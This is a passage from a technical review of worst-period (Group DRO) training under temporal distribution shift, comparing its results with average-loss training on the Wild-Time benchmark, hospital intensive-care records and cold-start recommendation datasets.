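Worst-period training needs groups, but a stream of dated records has no natural boundaries. Yao and colleagues' version of the method, GroupDRO-T, slides a window of L periods along the T training periods, one period at a time, and treats each position as a group. This gives T − L + 1 groups. With six years and a three-year window, the groups are years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6.

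Using windows instead of single years makes the ambiguity set smaller, and the method guards less against one terrible year. A window's loss is an average over its years, so a terrible year gets only about a third of the weight in the loss of any three-year window that contains it.

Overlapping windows also give extra weight to the middle of the record. The method draws training examples equally from every window, and in the six-year example year 3 belongs to three windows while year 6 belongs to one. If all years have equally many records, the latest year supplies a twelfth of the draws instead of a sixth. The effect could be much larger on the satellite data, where 74% of the training images date from 2010–2012, the years closest to the test period. With all nine possible three-year windows, equal draws would cut the share of those years to 28%, before any loss-based reweighting.

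It is hard to be sure which windows the experiments used. Yao and colleagues' appendix lists ten windows of five years for the yearbook task, where T − L + 1 is 37, and three windows of three years for the satellite task, where it is nine. For the hospital tasks it lists a window length of three, although the training data contain only two three-year blocks. The released code sets the number and length of windows separately, so some runs may have used only some of the possible windows.

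Wild-Time tuned each method by holding out 10% of the records from every training period (20% for the hospital tasks) and searching a grid of settings, then retrained it on all the training data. No test period influenced the choice of settings. Real users also have to tune without future data, so these results are more credible than gains that depend on tuning with test data.

### The scores

The table gives the paper's main results, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets. All figures are percentages.

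| Task | Average, average-loss training | Average, worst-period training | Worst period, average-loss training | Worst period, worst-period training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.50 (6.23) | 77.06 (1.67) | 63.09 (5.15) | 60.96 (1.83) |
| Satellite land use | 54.07 (0.25) | 43.87 (0.55) | 46.00 (0.79) | 36.60 (1.25) |
| Readmission | 61.33 (3.45) | 56.12 (4.35) | 59.46 (3.66) | 53.12 (4.41) |
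| Mortality (AUC) | 72.89 (8.96) | 76.88 (4.74) | 65.80 (12.3) | 71.40 (6.84) |
| HuffPost | 70.42 (1.15) | 69.53 (0.54) | 68.71 (1.36) | 67.68 (0.78) |
| arXiv | 45.94 (0.97) | 39.06 (0.54) | 44.09 (1.05) | 37.18 (0.52) |

Worst-period training did worse than average-loss training on five of the six tasks, both on average and in the worst future period. A lower average would have been acceptable if performance in the worst period had improved, since the method is meant to make that trade.

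Only two of the five failures are clear. On the satellite and arXiv tasks the gaps are about 10 and 7 points, and no standard deviation exceeds 1.3 points. The other four results, including the favourable one on mortality, are compatible with a tie. The gaps in average score are 5 points for readmission and 4 for mortality, but with three runs per method, the standard errors of those differences are about 3 and 6 points. Mortality also has the widest spread in the table, and Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same hospital's data that found methods of this kind less robust than average-loss training, perhaps because that study used different inputs and models.

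The table above uses the paper's numbers, but the online Wild-Time leaderboard gives satellite scores of 51.99% and 48.79% for average-loss training and 37.61% and 34.41% for worst-period training, which would make the failure larger. The leaderboard and one appendix table also list 54.69% as the worst-period readmission score for worst-period training. This is probably a copying error, because another method in the same column has the same score and standard deviation.

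### The cost without drift

Yao and colleagues also scored each model on held-out records from the training years, where there is no drift between training and test. The difference between that score and the average test score shows how much each model's performance dropped.

| Task | Training years, average-loss training | Training years, worst-period training | Fall, average-loss training | Fall, worst-period training |
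|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 96.04 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Satellite land use | 58.07 | 46.57 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Readmission | 73.00 | 69.70 | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| Mortality (AUC) | 90.89 | 89.22 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 78.04 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 49.78 | 7.8 | 10.7 |

Without drift, worst-period training scored 1.4 to 11.5 points lower than the baseline on all six tasks. Under drift, its score fell less than the baseline's on three tasks and more on the other three. Its small fall on the satellite task is not much of an advantage, because it started so low, and almost all of its deficit there was present before any drift.

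These scores are averages over the training years. The score in the worst training year would be more informative, because it is close to what the method optimises. If worst-period training raised that score, its failure on later data would mean that protection over past years did not extend to future ones. If the score did not rise, the training itself failed, and the experiment provides weaker evidence about the idea behind the method.

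### Possible explanations

In some tests by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO did little better than average-loss training because the models had memorised the training data. Memorisation cannot be the main problem on the satellite and arXiv tasks, because the two methods produced very different models there.

Too little training is more plausible. Both methods ran for the same number of steps. On the satellite task these were 3,000 batches of 64 images, about two and a half passes through the data. On the arXiv task, 6,000 batches of 64 titles covered only 38% of one pass. Yao and colleagues say that they applied the strong penalties and early stopping recommended for Group DRO, which make sense for a network that is about to memorise its data but may hold back one that has barely begun to fit it. (Elsewhere in the appendix they say that the satellite network had no penalty on large parameter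 values, so it is unclear how strong the regularisation was there.)

Consistent with this account, the arXiv scores hardly changed when Yao and colleagues cut the training data to a third: average-loss training went from 45.94% to 46.07%, and worst-period training from 39.06% to 39.71%. The number of training steps, rather than the number of records, seems to have limited the scores. A longer run might have narrowed the gap between the two methods, but these results don't show by how much.

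The same cut had a very different effect on the yearbook task. Average-loss training lost 2.5 points, while worst-period training lost 16.6, ending at 60.45% with a standard deviation of 7.1. The training set had shrunk to about 5,000 portraits spread over four decades, so each window contained few examples. The larger drop is a concern for anyone with a short or sparse record.

The choice of windows also affects the results, but no choice improved every task. Shortening the yearbook windows from five years to four lowered the worst-period score from 60.96% to 56.05%, while shortening the satellite windows from three years to two changed it by less than half a point. Removing the overlap between windows raised the satellite task's worst-period score from 36.60% to 45.50%, close to the 46.00% from average-loss training, though its average score was still 5.4 points lower. On the other five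 tasks, removing the overlap lowered the worst-period score by 0.4 to 4 points. Yao and colleagues also tested Group DRO without their sliding windows, and it usually did slightly worse.

Even when the best of these versions is picked for each task in hindsight, worst-period training still does worse than average-loss training in the worst future period on the same five tasks. Bad windows therefore explain much of the size of the satellite failure, but not why the method never clearly won.

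Equal sampling from windows may account for some of the accuracy loss attributed above to the worst-case objective. Two other methods in the benchmark, CORAL-T and IRM-T, used the same windows and sampling. CORAL-T makes the network's internal features similar across windows, while IRM-T looks for features that support the same predictor in every window. Both also scored below average-loss training on the satellite task (49.43% and 45.00%) and the arXiv task (42.32% and 35.75%). However, plain fine-tuning, which trains on one period after another without windows, also scored only about 44% on the satellite task. On the arXiv task it reached 50.31%, well above every method that used windows. This would be expected if training on recent data helps on the arXiv task and overlapping windows reduce the weight of that data.

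Tuning on past data might also have hurt performance. The held-out records came from the same years as the training records, so the search favoured settings that suited those years. A method meant for new conditions may need settings that perform slightly worse on past data. The appendix experiments don't test this. A user would face the same problem, because they would also have only past data for tuning.

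### Drift that past periods cannot represent

The simplest explanation is that the groups did not contain the changes that mattered. Yao and colleagues trained average-loss models on data from all periods, including the test periods, to see how much knowledge of the later years would help. They do not say that they excluded the test records themselves from this training set, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

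| Task | Average score, trained on earlier years | Average score, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 81.98 | 94.57 |
| Satellite land use | 54.07 | 57.80 |
| Readmission | 61.33 | 57.18 |
| Mortality (AUC) | 72.89 | 91.00 |
| HuffPost | 70.42 | 78.11 |
| arXiv | 45.94 | 52.12 |

(The first yearbook figure differs from the 79.50% in the main results and matches the score for fine-tuning, so it may be another slip.)

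The yearbook gap is large because no weighting of portraits from the 1930s and the 1960s can show a model the hairstyles of the 1980s. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) describes the drift in these portraits as mostly a gradual change in P(x), with new styles of photography, lighting and fashion. With this kind of drift, one flexible model can be accurate in every period, and average-loss training already scored 98% on held-out portraits from the training years. Worst-period training therefore had little conflict between past periods to resolve.

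Accuracy on the yearbook task does not always fall as the gap between training and test years grows. It does in the *Drift Happens* experiments, but Yao and colleagues saw higher accuracy in 1991–1996 than in 1981–1986. Perhaps the fashions of the 1980s differed more from those before 1971 than the fashions of the 1990s did.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* describes the satellite task as a mixture of shifts over time and between places. Yao and colleagues took the earlier and later images from parts of an older benchmark that cover different locations, so a model has to handle new places as well as new years. Training on groups defined by date alone doesn't directly prepare it for new places. The possible gain was also small, since knowledge of the later years added 3.7 points on average, while worst-period training lost 10.

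On the readmission task, adding data from the test years lowered accuracy by 4 points, although Yao and colleagues describe large gains on all tasks. If data from those years doesn't help, a lack of it can't be what made the model inaccurate, so I would give the readmission result little weight as evidence about defences against drift.

### How the choice of data affects the verdict

Yao and colleagues accepted a dataset only if it showed a large fall in performance. They then tried several splits of each dataset, using 40% to 80% of the periods for training and the rest for testing, and kept the one on which the performance of average-loss training fell furthest. This selection favours alternative methods because it picks conditions in which the standard method does badly. Worst-period training still did not clearly win on any task, which is stronger evidence against it than the same result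 on a random split would be.

Because of this selection, the falls in performance are larger than a typical user should expect, so they can't be used to estimate how much drift usually reduces accuracy. The benchmark also doesn't cover all kinds of drift. Yao and colleagues left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to their targets because its drift was sudden. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72 with training data from all years, but 0.36 with data from earlier years alone. They also left out a dataset of monthly weather records, on which a model trained on earlier months was only 1.5 points less accurate than one trained on all months.

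The missing weather data matter particularly for this method because it is best suited to recurrent drift, and seasons recur. The six remaining tasks mostly involve change in which new fashions, technologies and research topics replace old ones. Broadly, worst-period training didn't help with this gradual change into new conditions, where its theoretical guarantee is also weakest. The six tasks barely test its value under recurrent drift.

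### Later reruns

Group DRO has remained a common baseline. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) describes GroupDRO-T among the methods for drifting tabular data, and *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators* (2024) compares its method with Group DRO on satellite images divided into 19 periods. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* took many of the benchmark's methods and added a final round of training on reweighted records. On the yearbook task, this improved most of them but left Group DRO's accuracy about the same.

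The most useful rerun is in *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025). They trained a model at each successive date in the record, rather than using one fixed split, and tested it on the next ten years for the yearbook task, three for HuffPost, and six for the other two. Average-loss training used all the data available up to each date. The worst-period score here is the lowest future score for each training date, averaged over the dates. The table gives means over five runs.

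| Task | Average, average-loss training | Average, Group DRO | Worst period, average-loss training | Worst period, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 92.10 | 86.37 | 86.67 | 79.76 |
| Satellite land use | 32.76 | 30.77 | 27.76 | 26.11 |
| HuffPost | 69.37 | 67.55 | 66.46 | 64.61 |
| arXiv | 42.81 | 40.58 | 38.05 | 35.44 |

Group DRO was behind on all four tasks by both measures. A model updated step by step and used as it stood at the latest date also beat it on all four. The standard deviations are at most 1.7 points on the yearbook task and below 1 point on the others, so the direction of these results is more certain than it was in 2022. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the models were trained on different amounts of data and tested on different years. Still, the 2-point gap on the satellite task suggests that much of the 10-point gap in the original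 benchmark came from its particular set-up.

Madaan and colleagues followed the implementation of Yao and colleagues, so any weakness in how the original code formed or sampled its groups may have carried over. Averaging over many training dates removes the advantage that the hand-picked splits gave to the challengers, and Group DRO did no better without that advantage. Madaan and colleagues did not rerun the hospital tasks, so the only favourable result, on mortality, still rests on three noisy runs.

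## Hospital records: predicting outcomes for later patients

Worst-period training scored higher than average-loss training on only one Wild-Time task, predicting deaths in a Boston hospital. Earlier the same year, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, had tried the method on intensive-care patients from the same hospital. They predicted four outcomes, trained 20 networks for each condition, compared with three in Wild-Time, and found no clear benefit.

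### Four outcomes in intensive care

Both studies used the MIMIC-IV database, which groups data into three-year blocks: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Guo and colleagues randomly selected one intensive-care stay per adult and made every prediction four hours after the stay began. When predicting ventilation and sepsis, they excluded patients who had the outcome by then.

| Outcome | Definition | Patients, 2017–2019 | Share with outcome, 2008–2010 | Share with outcome, 2017–2019 |
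|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | In hospital, within 7 days | 10,060 | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Long stay | More than 3 further days in intensive care | 10,060 | 29.8% | 35.2% |
| Ventilation | Invasive ventilation starts within 24 hours | 7,311 | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Sepsis | Develops within 7 days | 7,161 | 12.7% | 10.6% |

The models were plain feedforward networks. Their inputs were demographic details, earlier diagnoses and procedures, prescriptions, laboratory results, and bedside measurements from the first four hours.

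Guo and colleagues applied worst-period training to three blocks of years from 2008 to 2016, treating each block as a group, and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. They compared it with average-loss training on the same years and with four methods, including IRM and CORAL, designed to make a network's features or predictions similar across periods. Three of those four methods also had a version that could use up to 1,500 records from 2017–2019 without their outcomes.

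### The size of the drift

The main measure was AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used in Wild-Time. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every patient with the outcome above every patient without it scores 1. To measure drift, Guo and colleagues compared a network trained to minimise average loss on data from 2008–2010 with one trained on data from 2017–2019, testing both on patients from the later period. This is close to a measure of regret, with the newer network standing in for the best attainable one.

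The largest fall was for sepsis, at 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). This means the old network put about nine more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. Drift was also marked for long stays but much milder for deaths and ventilation, so the study tests the defence under both degrees of drift.

The confidence intervals look narrow. They come from 10,000 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results. The test set included only about 114 patients with sepsis from 2017–2019 (15% of 7,161 patients, of whom 10.6% had sepsis), and an AUROC based on so few cases normally has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. The intervals probably reflect differences between the 20 networks more than which patients happened to be in the test set, so a small "significant" difference between two methods might not hold for other patients.

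### Little gain from robustness, more from newer records

Guo and colleagues summarise the robust methods together. Across methods and outcomes, the difference in AUROC from average-loss training ranged from −0.003 to 0.050. Some models did significantly better than average-loss training and others significantly worse. Because the range covers all the robust methods, it does not show whether worst-period training improved or reduced AUROC for each outcome.

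It is also unclear which score they subtracted from which. If a positive number means that the robust method did better, some robust method gained 0.050, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the methods "failed to produce more robust models". If it means that average-loss training did better, no robust method gained more than 0.003 on any outcome. The second reading fits the conclusion better, and Guo and colleagues write falls in AUROC as positive numbers elsewhere. But it would also mean that some robust method lost 0.050, which is more than half the size of the largest drift they measured, and they call all the differences relatively small.

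Newer records were more clearly useful. Average-loss training on 2008–2016 records beat average-loss training on 2008–2010 records by up to 0.049 (0.041 to 0.057). Having more records may explain part of this gain, since the training set for predicting deaths grew from about 6,300 patients to about 20,400. Some drift remained, as the network trained on 2008–2016 records was up to 0.071 behind the one trained on 2017–2019 records, although it was not always behind for deaths and ventilation. The 0.049 and 0.071 are the largest differences across the four outcomes, and may come from different outcomes.

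Tuning may partly explain why the robust methods differed so little from average-loss training. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it departs from ordinary training, and the search tended to choose weak values that barely affected the networks. In worst-period training, for example, a small enough step size leaves the weights on the periods almost equal. But Guo and colleagues also tried stronger values and found no gain, so weak settings can't be the whole explanation.

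The tuning still had two weaknesses. The validation patients came from 2014–2016, the block closest to the test years, but the training set also included patients from that block. Guo and colleagues therefore never selected settings by how well they worked in a period the network had not seen. They also reused the other network settings chosen for average-loss training. Group DRO often needs much heavier regularisation than average-loss training, so a stronger robustness setting alone may not have given it a fair test.

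### What the drift meant for a hundred patients

Guo and colleagues illustrated what these numbers mean in practice with a hypothetical group of 100 patients entering intensive care, 11 of whom would develop sepsis. In this example, a doctor would treat a patient differently if the predicted risk of sepsis was above 10%.

| Training data | Test patients | Missed cases among 11 with sepsis | False alarms among 89 without |
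|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 later records without outcomes | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

A hospital that kept using the oldest network would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it expected. Retraining on records up to 2016 would avoid two of the five missed cases and three of the 32 false alarms.

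The fourth row shows adversarial learning, which trains the network's features so that a second network can't tell from them which period a patient came from. Guo and colleagues chose it to represent the robust methods and did not make the same calculation for worst-period training. Its one fewer false alarm is due to rounding, since the adversarially trained network and the one it is compared with both correctly cleared 68% of the patients without sepsis.

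The last row looks worse than the third on missed cases because, at the same threshold, the network trained on 2017–2019 raised fewer alarms, both true and false. A user who minded missed cases much more than false alarms might prefer the network trained on older data, despite the drift.

### Two mortality results from one hospital

Wild-Time's mortality task appears to give a different result for the same hospital, with worst-period training ahead by 0.040 AUROC (4 points). But the problems in the two studies are quite different.

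| | Intensive-care study | Wild-Time mortality task |
|---|---|---|
| Records | One intensive-care stay for each of 38,867 adults | 270,617 hospital admissions, each treated as a separate record |
| Inputs | Demographic details, medical history, laboratory results and bedside measurements | Diagnosis and treatment codes for the admission |
| Outcome | Death in hospital within 7 days | Death at any time during the hospital stay |
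| Training years | 2008–2016 | 2008–2013 |
| Test years | 2017–2019 | 2014–2019 |
| Network | Feedforward | Transformer |
| Runs per method | 20 | 3 |
| Worst-period training compared with average-loss training | At most 0.050 apart, direction unclear | 0.040 higher, with a standard error of about 0.06 |

The results don't strictly conflict, because the Wild-Time gain in the last row is smaller than its standard error. The gain also looks fragile in Yao and colleagues' other results. It halved without their sliding windows, vanished when the windows did not overlap, and shrank to about two points when they cut the training data to a third.

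Other methods also produced similar gains. CORAL-T, IRM-T and LISA all beat average-loss training by 3 to 5 points. LISA trains on blends of records that share an outcome, and Yao and colleagues ran it without dividing the data into periods. Because these methods have such different aims, the most likely explanation for their similar gains is that the baseline had unlucky runs or that almost any change to ordinary training would have helped. In either case, the gain from worst-period training would not be evidence that preparing for the worst period helps.

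Wild-Time also had more drift than the intensive-care study. A defence could have recovered up to about 18 points in Wild-Time, but predictions of death in the intensive-care study drifted so little that even a perfect defence could not have gained much.

The choice of split probably contributed to this difference. Yao and colleagues could train on either two or three of the four blocks, and they kept the split that gave the larger fall in performance. Guo and colleagues trained on three blocks. Wild-Time did not use that split, which suggests that it would have produced a smaller fall.

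The inputs may matter even more. Guo and colleagues left out diagnosis and procedure codes because these were not yet available in the first four hours of the stay. Wild-Time uses the codes for the whole admission, which a doctor would not have while the patient's survival was still in doubt. These codes also depend on how a hospital keeps its records. American hospitals changed from the ICD-9 coding system to ICD-10 in October 2015, after Wild-Time's training years but before the intensive-care study's training years ended.

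Yao and colleagues describe their inputs as ICD-9 codes throughout. If many later admissions had missing or unfamiliar codes, that could explain both the large fall and the wide differences between runs, because a network learns nothing about codes that are absent from its training data. No mixture of the earlier periods would contain the new codes either. Neither study tested this explanation, but both support the simpler explanations that Wild-Time has more drift and much more noise. The sepsis result is therefore the more useful guide, since it combines marked drift with many runs, and the robust methods brought no clear improvement there.

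### Pretraining on health records

Much of the same team next tried a different defence. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) used electronic health records (EHRs) from Stanford's hospitals to train a network to predict which medical codes would appear on a patient's next recorded day. They then fixed the network's parameters and used its summary of each patient as the input to a simple logistic regression, which predicted the patient's outcomes.

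They compared this with a logistic regression on indicators for the codes and abnormal results in a patient's record. Both predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and transfer to intensive care. They trained the regressions on admissions from 2009–2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021.

The simpler model clearly got worse over time on two outcomes, long stays and transfers to intensive care. On these, its AUROC fell by an average of 7% after five to nine years, compared with 3% for the pretrained version. For transfers alone, the falls were 8.0% and 3.3%. The pretrained version also had the higher AUROC in both the training years and the later ones on every outcome except readmission, so its smaller fall was not due to starting lower.

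Pretraining did not help on every task. For readmission, the pretrained model's performance had fallen by 7.3% in 2017–2021, compared with 4.4% for the simpler model. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates, was sometimes worse. This matters in cases like the sepsis example, where treatment depends on whether the predicted risk passes 10%.

More pretraining data generally improved the predictions, but the larger sets also included more recent patients, so it is hard to separate the benefit of size from that of recency. The largest network had 42 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

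Guo, Steinberg and colleagues did not include worst-period training in their comparison, and their data came from a different hospital from the 2022 study, so we can't use their results to rank the two defences directly. They did show that better inputs can slow the decline in performance of a model trained in the ordinary way, without having to decide which past period was worst.

Methods that adapt to later patients have also had some success. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) tested several of them on two collections of records, one split by region and the other by date. In the collection split by date, the training data came from patients from 2012–2021 and the test data from patients admitted later. Most of the methods beat a model without adaptation, but adversarial learning helped very little, as in the intensive-care study.

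### Mixtures of past years with some recent outcomes

Two studies from 2026 again apply worst-case training to dated health records, but add a small sample of recent patients whose outcomes are known. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary Group DRO as often too conservative for the current population. Its method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each period and treats mixtures of those models as possible future models. It discards mixtures that predict recent patients' outcomes badly and optimises for the worst case among the rest.

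The researchers tested ADAPT on records from 2005 to 2021 of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The task was to predict suicide attempts within a year of a visit. They report that ADAPT was more stable than existing methods through the change in diagnosis codes and the pandemic.

Their simulations also include the maximin estimator, a method close to worst-period training. It maximises the smallest improvement over a model that ignores the inputs, which can make it even more cautious than minimising the largest loss. Suppose a risk factor had a coefficient of 0.2 in one period and 1 in another, with squared loss and equal noise. Worst-period training would choose 0.6, halfway between them. The maximin estimator would choose 0.2, because any larger value would give a smaller improvement in the period with the weaker effect. Beating the maximin estimator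 therefore doesn't show that a method would also beat worst-period training.

The simulations also suit methods based on mixtures, because Xiong and colleagues generated each new period's coefficients by mixing earlier ones and adding random shocks. They also included one abrupt change, in the eighth of 15 periods. Apart from the shocks and that change, the simulated future was close to what the theory behind these methods assumes, so the hospital records are the harder test.

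In the second study, *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and Cai (2026) show a problem with comparing every candidate to a model fitted only to recent patients. If the ambiguity set includes the recent distribution, this comparison always selects the recent model. That model's excess loss relative to itself is zero under every distribution, while any other model has a positive excess loss when the future matches recent conditions.

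Their method, GUARD, avoids this by giving less weight to mixtures whose coefficients are uncertain. For a single coefficient, if the estimates from different periods have independent errors, it chooses the weights $\gamma_\ell$ that minimise

$$\sum_\ell \gamma_\ell^2 v_\ell + \lambda\left(\sum_\ell \gamma_\ell b_\ell - b_0\right)^2,$$

where $b_\ell$ is the coefficient in period $\ell$, $v_\ell$ is the variance of its estimate, $b_0$ is the recent coefficient, and $\lambda$ sets how close the answer must stay to it. The weights are at least zero and add up to 1. Suppose that the recent coefficient is 1 with a variance of 0.25, because few outcomes are known, and an older one is 0.8 with a variance of 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$, GUARD puts about 83% of the weight on the older period and chooses a coefficient of about 0.83.

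Xiong and colleagues used GUARD to predict disease activity in patients with rheumatoid arthritis from more than a decade of records. They report that, with a small number of known outcomes per year, GUARD stayed accurate for several years, while models fitted only to recent patients and standard methods of borrowing from older data became much less accurate.

This is encouraging evidence for using old periods, but weaker evidence for preparing for the worst one. The same paper proves that GUARD's solution also minimises the average squared distance from the recent model when the coefficients contain random errors. In the example, GUARD relies on the older period because that period's estimate is more precise, regardless of how badly any model performed there.

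## Recommending new items when item features drift

The clearest reported success for a robust method under temporal drift comes from online shopping and video. *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TDRO, a method for training recommenders to suggest items that no user has yet tried. TDRO beat ordinary training on all three of the paper's datasets. It is related to worst-period training, but its groups are kinds of item instead of periods, and it adds a term that gives recent periods more weight. The comparisons below use recommendation accuracy, not regret.

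### Items without a history

Most recommenders learn from interactions such as clicks and purchases. They represent each item by a list of numbers fitted to the users who chose it, which doesn't help with items nobody has chosen yet. This is a large problem for video platforms. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that users upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. The usual remedy is to train a network on old items to predict interactions from features, such as a category or a thumbnail image, and apply it to new items.

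Item features can drift over time, as when a pandemic shifts new products towards sanitary goods, an example given by Lin and colleagues. They divided the videos on a real platform into three periods by upload date and found that the average thumbnail features changed from each period to the next. Training that minimises average loss fits the most common kinds of old item best, and these kinds may be rare among new items.

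### When the worst group is the wrong one

Group DRO protects the kinds of item that average-loss training neglects, so it seems a natural response. Lin and colleagues object that the group with the highest loss today may not be the one that matters tomorrow. Suppose a shop sells three kinds of clothing, and we compare two models by their loss on each.

| Model | Losses on kinds A, B and C | Loss if new items are 20% A, 70% B, 10% C | Loss if new items are 10% A, 20% B, 70% C |
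|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 1, 2, 4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Group DRO | 2.5, 3, 3 | 2.9 | 2.95 |

Group DRO's guarantee holds in both futures, since its loss never exceeds 3. But if kind B becomes popular, the shop has given up accuracy on B to protect against a boom in C that doesn't happen. Someone who saw from the sales record that B was growing would want a model that does well on B.

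The objection is weaker when the record shows no clear trend, or when a trend might reverse. The worst group also need not be small and unimportant, although Lin and colleagues often describe it that way. In an earlier study of book recommendations, *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience* (Wen, Yi and colleagues, 2022), readers with niche tastes were the smallest group but got the most accurate recommendations.

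### S-DRO, the earlier robust recommender

Wen and colleagues grouped users, rather than items, by how much they liked popular titles. They retrained a film recommender ten times on simulated reactions to its own suggestions. The relevance of its suggestions to niche users fell from 0.3 to 0.09, while the average over all users stayed level. Group DRO kept the worst group's score roughly steady.

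Plain Group DRO has a practical weakness here, because recommendation data are sparse. A small group may have only a few examples in a training batch, so its measured loss jumps about and its weight jumps with it. Streaming DRO (S-DRO) replaces the batch loss $L_g^{(t)}$ of group g with a running average,

$$\tilde L_g^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde L_g^{(t-1)} + \alpha L_g^{(t)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a value that worked well in the experiments, each new batch supplies a tenth of the estimate.

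Wen and colleagues measured Recall@100, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the recommender's top 100 suggestions, averaged over users. For the worst-off group of users, S-DRO raised it from 0.193 to 0.222 on films and from 0.123 to 0.139 on books. Average recall also rose, from 0.356 to 0.365 on films and from 0.130 to 0.146 on books. However, the same groups of users appeared in training and testing, which is an easier problem than recommending a kind of item that is only now becoming common.

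### Adding a trend to the worst-case rule

TDRO keeps the running average and the group weights, but changes what makes a group's weight grow. Before training, a clustering algorithm sorts the old items into K groups with similar features, and the interactions are put in date order and cut into E periods. Each group j then gets the score

$$s_j = (1-\lambda)\,\bar L_j + \lambda \left\langle g_j,\; \sum_{e=1}^{E} \exp(pe) \sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i^e \right\rangle.$$

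Here $\bar L_j$ is the average loss of group j, and $g_j$ is its gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. The gradient of group i in period e is $g_i^e$, and the weighted sum of the $g_i^e$ is the trend gradient. Angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way.

The second term estimates how the next training step would affect every group if it used only group j. A step of size $\eta$ on group j lowers the loss of group i in period e by about $\eta\langle g_j, g_i^e\rangle$. The sum of these reductions, with more weight on later periods, measures how much training on group j would help with recent data from all groups. With five periods and p = 0.5, the last period gets about 7.4 times as much weight as the first. Lin and colleagues drop the factor $\eta$, which only changes what a given value of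 $\lambda$ means.

Each round then proceeds as in Group DRO, with the score in place of the loss. In Lin and colleagues' published code, the example run for Amazon uses five groups, five periods and $\lambda = 0.3$.

Suppose a shop sells two groups of items, formal shoes and trainers, with equally many sales of each in each of two periods. Shoppers choose formal shoes unpredictably, so the loss on them is high and training can hardly reduce it. Trainers have a lower loss, but their designs changed in the second period and the model does not yet fit the new ones. For simplicity, let each group depend on its own single parameter, and choose p so that the two periods have weights of 2 and 4.

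| | Formal shoes | Trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient in periods 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 2 |
| Average gradient | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trend gradient | 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Inner product | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| Score with $\lambda = 0$ | 2 | 1 |
| Score with $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.85 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1 |

The worst-case term puts more weight on formal shoes, and the trend term puts more on trainers. If the groups start with equal weights and the step size for the weights is 0.2, one round with $\lambda = 0$ moves the weights to 55% on formal shoes and 45% on trainers. With $\lambda = 0.3$, trainers get 56%. Trainers get the larger weight once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.13.

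The example also shows that the second term is only loosely a "trend". Trainers score highly because the model makes errors on recent trainers that training can correct, not because more people are buying them. Since $g_i^e$ comes from an average loss, the formula as written gives a group no extra weight for having more sales in a later period. It also doesn't project changes forward. TDRO only reweights old items, so it can't help with a kind of item that has no precedent among them. When $\lambda$ is above zero, the method no longer minimises the worst group's loss, so the guarantee for mixtures of past groups no longer applies.

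### Results on clothing and video

Lin and colleagues used three datasets: clothing sold on Amazon, videos from an unnamed platform (Micro-video), and videos from Kwai. For the first two, they trained on the earliest 80% of interactions, validated on the next 10% and tested on the last 10%. They added S-DRO and TDRO to two existing recommenders, CLCRec and GAR. CLCRec trains the representation of an item's features to match the one learned from its interactions, and GAR uses adversarial training to make the two representations hard to tell apart.

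The table gives Recall@20 for CLCRec. The score for new items comes from a separate test in which the recommender ranks only items absent from the training data.

| Dataset and items ranked | CLCRec | CLCRec with S-DRO | CLCRec with TDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all items | 0.0106 | 0.0121 | 0.0130 |
| Amazon, new items | 0.0135 | 0.0144 | 0.0166 |
| Micro-video, all items | 0.0583 | 0.0656 | 0.0703 |
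| Micro-video, new items | 0.0623 | 0.0719 | 0.0761 |
| Kwai, all items | 0.0743 | 0.0661 | 0.0841 |
| Kwai, new items | 0.0160 | 0.0172 | 0.0186 |

The scores are low because each recommender has to find a few items in a whole catalogue. On Amazon, TDRO's top 20 contained 1.3% of the items a user went on to choose, compared with 1.06% for CLCRec alone, a relative gain of 23%. The relative gains on all items were 21% on Micro-video and 13% on Kwai. TDRO also raised recall on old items on every dataset.

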